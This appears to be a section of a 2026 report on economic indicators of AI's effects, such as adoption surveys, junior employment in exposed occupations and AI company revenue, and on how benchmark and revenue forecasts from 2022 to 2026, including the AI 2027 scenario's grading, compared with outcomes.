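Surveys of AI adoption can differ even on the direction of change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that two surveys found the share of US workers using generative AI at work still rising towards 50% in 2026, while another found that it had fallen. In one of the two surveys that showed a rise, the share had reached 41% in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier.

Even an accurate adoption rate is a poor measure of how heavily people use AI. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who runs agents all day both count as users. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. An adoption rate also saturates like a benchmark, because once nearly everyone uses AI, the rate can't rise much further, however much more work AI does.

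Usage records from AI services measure intensity of use better, but customers differ between services. Carollo and colleagues cite data in which fewer than 6% of businesses used platforms associated with open models, while services that direct requests to the cheapest suitable model showed open models gaining quickly. Those services attract sophisticated, heavy users, so their data may be an early sign of a wider trend or may just reflect unusual customers. The amount of text that models process is also a poor measure of useful work, since a better model may need less text to do the same job.

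### Jobs in exposed occupations

Payroll records are probably the best early evidence on employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 US firms, with 4.6 million workers in the sample when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Researchers rank more than 730 occupations by how much AI could affect their tasks.

| Growth in employment per year, November 2022 to April 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
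|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Ages 22 to 25 | −3.8% | 2.0% |

Young people's employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear pattern in occupations where users work on tasks with AI. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some junior work.

A fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, about 2.8% of the sample would be both young and highly exposed. A 3.8% annual fall in that group would lower total employment by only about 0.1% a year.

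Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the fall in junior employment. One US study found that junior employment dropped in firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't. Researchers in Denmark found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged workers to use AI. Another study attributed the decline in junior hiring to remote work, and some of the trends may have started before ChatGPT. The payroll sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it would miss junior jobs at new companies.

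The Danish result counts most against an AI explanation, because AI should have the largest effect where people use it most. But firms' encouragement is only a rough measure of use. It would help to have more studies comparing similar firms with different levels of actual use, and to track whether the decline spreads to older workers. The Stanford data already show a smaller decline among workers up to age 34.

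### Which series could warn, and of what

| Series | What it could warn of | What it could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre investment | More capable models, if computing power remains important | That companies expect large profits |
| AI company revenue | Effects on national output | That customers find current models useful |
| Adoption and usage | Gains in productivity | That AI has spread |
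| Junior jobs in exposed occupations | Wider changes in employment | Harm to young workers, if AI is the cause |
| Real interest rates | Faster growth, in theory | Very little |
| Output, productivity and capital's share of income | Nothing early | Large effects on the economy |

Revenue is probably the best of these warnings for the economy as a whole, if analysts separate market growth from shifts between companies. Junior employment is a better warning for workers, who could lose jobs even while output grew normally. Productivity and output are the most convincing evidence that AI has changed the economy, but anyone who waited for them might be too late to respond, as Kokotajlo argues.

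None of these series is a good measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. AI researchers are too few to affect national employment or productivity, and a company can use a new model internally for months before the model earns any revenue from customers. Investment and the price of computing power might rise if AI research sped up, but they would also rise if demand for existing models grew. Detecting faster AI research early still requires records from inside AI companies.

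## How forecasts based on proxies have turned out

People follow proxies mostly to predict what comes next, whereas company records and economic statistics describe what has already happened. Enough forecasts have now come due to check how well this works. A forecaster can misjudge how fast the proxy will rise, or get that right but wrongly expect a real-world effect to follow.

### Choosing a curve

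The simplest forecast extends a proxy's past trend, so it depends on the curve the forecaster chooses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: Epoch's own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

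Epoch compared the curves with a backtest. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the results of the next six months and measured the error. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. To check that the best curve hadn't come first by chance, Epoch also dropped data points to see whether the ranking changed.

On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, gave the most accurate forecast. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because developers did not train their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

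This is good evidence that progress on maths and programming tests sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change. Epoch chose its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch can't say exactly how fast the measures are now growing.

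### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts registered in advance avoid the problem of hindsight. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people conducted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
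|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
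| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, but the forecasters were somewhat lucky with the timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. If the survey had closed a month earlier, its FrontierMath forecast would have been far too low.

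OpenAI's audit implies that a model can score at most around 84% on SWE-bench without having seen the answers. The median forecaster probably predicted a higher score than that, so the forecast may have been too high for a reason unrelated to the pace of AI.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion rather than $4.7 billion, which accounts for a factor of nearly 1.4. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it rose about 4.8-fold.

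Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much.

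### Too slow in 2026

Forecasts for 2026 did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

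Todd's forecasts were more ambitious than most. In August 2025 he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies.

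Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% may be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that gain by nine months in percentage points gives a forecast of about 70% for September 2026, when the actual score was 94%. Extending it in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line, gives about 90%. If the trend instead starts from o3's 24%, the log-odds forecast falls to about 55%. The right scale helps, but with so few data points the forecast still depends heavily on where the trend begins.

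Other forecasters seem to have relied on an old trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, but METR had published a much shorter doubling time in January. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

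The panel's coding forecast failed just as quickly, though the evidence of its failure is thinner. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, also by the Institute, notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem was worth almost 7 points, and the 14% forecast meant that models would solve about two.

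### Four surprises or one?

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers. Participants gave these average probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

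| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (a reading test) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvements in language models probably drove all four outcomes, so multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would understate the chance they gave to the whole set. If the Olympiad result could only have happened if the other three did too, that chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. An error that large is embarrassing but could be bad luck. If the outcomes were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would have been disastrously wrong.

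The same problem affects Todd's results. FrontierMath scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all benefited from reasoning models, so they are closer to one test of whether people saw a single acceleration coming than to four separate tests of how well people forecast AI.

Participants in the tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, for instance by expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply sceptical of all technology. The results also support comparing every forecast with a naive one. Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but the evidence didn't show that it beat the formula.

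### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a connected series of predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

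The components differed a great deal. The scenario expected SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months late. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. (Naam's comparison with company records suggests that agents are much further behind the scenario on real research.)

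The overall grade also depends on how the authors combine these results. Averaging by category gives 65%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how much hardware it uses.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been one of the worst misses. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in the list of predictions rather than from faster progress.

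The authors use the grade to forecast new dates by stretching the rest of the scenario to match the observed pace. One milestone is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. It would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The authors assume that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace.

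That assumption soon looked doubtful. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's November assessment of Anthropic implied that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. This speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. METR's estimate is very uncertain, so the scenario may not be behind reality on this measure. But readers could not tell from a single grade of 70% to 90% that the most consequential prediction might be too slow.

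### From maths tests to open problems

Mathematics is the best example of gains on a proxy coming before an important result outside the test. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

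The test scores had risen first, with AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and about 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the arguments of experts who forecast the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the Olympiad and FrontierMath. Those who gave low ones replied that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a whole career. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027.

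The experts who took the scores seriously seem to have been closer to the truth. They had stated their reasons in advance, which makes this better evidence than a correlation noticed afterwards. But the scores weren't their only evidence, since many also cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

Forecasters also couldn't tell from the scores when to expect the breakthrough. Todd followed the scores closely but gave only a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas. Other forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for proxies, because people or computers can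 check the answers to both the tests and the open problems.

The evidence on hacking is less direct. The best Cybench score more than doubled in 2025, and OpenAI raised its cybersecurity risk rating the same year, but that rating is the company's own judgement of what its models can do, so it is closer to a second proxy than to a real-world result. A better test would record each model's Cybench score at release and later count the previously unknown flaws it helped people find in widely used software. If models with higher scores helped find more flaws than their release dates alone would predict, Cybench would have some predictive validity.

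### Coding scores and sales

Coding agents became much more useful as their scores improved. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes rapid growth in METR's time horizons alongside a surge in the popularity of coding agents. Annualised revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code rose from just over $500 million in September 2025 to more than $2.5 billion by April 2026.

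In 2025, scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose less than forecasters expected, while AI revenue rose much more than expected. Anyone who lowered a revenue forecast in mid-2025 because of the disappointing scores would have made it less accurate. Time horizons were a better guide, but they rose during the same months as revenue, so it isn't clear that they gave much warning.

Lifland and colleagues propose a more precise link in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They find that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 17% per point. Epoch had hoped to find this kind of relationship. However, Lifland and colleagues also estimate that the index is rising by 15 points a year, so the rule predicts tenfold growth a year, and a forecaster could get the same answer from Anthropic's past growth without using the index.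 The two methods will give different forecasts only if the index starts rising faster or more slowly. Lifland and colleagues don't expect the rule to hold for long, and use growth of five- to sevenfold a year as their median.

### Effects that came late or not at all

Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, nearly tripled in 2025, but the AI Futures Project judged that computer-use agents had struggled to catch on with ordinary users, as *AI 2027* had predicted. The benchmark's tasks are simple and self-contained, and people may want more reliability before they let an agent book their travel.

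Public concern also responded more slowly than forecasters expected. In the survey for 2025, the median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. The same kind of polling question produced the largest error in the August grading of *AI 2027*. The graders think AI did become much more prominent and that they may have chosen a poor measure of this.

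According to Todd, most forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but correctly expected that even large gains would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. *AI 2027*, by contrast, had to lower its estimate of how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025, after METR's trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with it.

### Who chose the questions?

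How accurate AI forecasts look depends on which predictions people grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five settled so far came true. The failures include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Bold predictions attract attention partly because they are unlikely, so a list of them makes AI look overhyped, even though benchmark forecasts from the same period make it look underestimated.

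Unclear questions also make forecasts harder to interpret. In the LEAP survey, experts who gave high probabilities for the Millennium problems tended to count any meaningful help from AI as "substantially assisting", while those who gave low ones wanted a contribution that people couldn't have made without it. Some also had the prize in mind, which nobody can win until at least two years after a solution is published. Two experts could therefore have agreed about what AI would do by 2027 and given very different answers. Questions can become obsolete, too. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category before the year was over.

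The biggest limitation is that most of these results come from one unusually fast period. Earlier forecasts did not show the same bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and concludes that their overall view of progress was about right six years on. Since 2024, anyone who always guessed high would have forecast benchmark results well, even without a good understanding of AI. If progress slowed, the same habit would lead them to overestimate it.

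Short-term accuracy is also no guide to whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with the probability they gave to a global catastrophe by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, which may be too late to help people choose between forecasts of a takeoff in the next few years.
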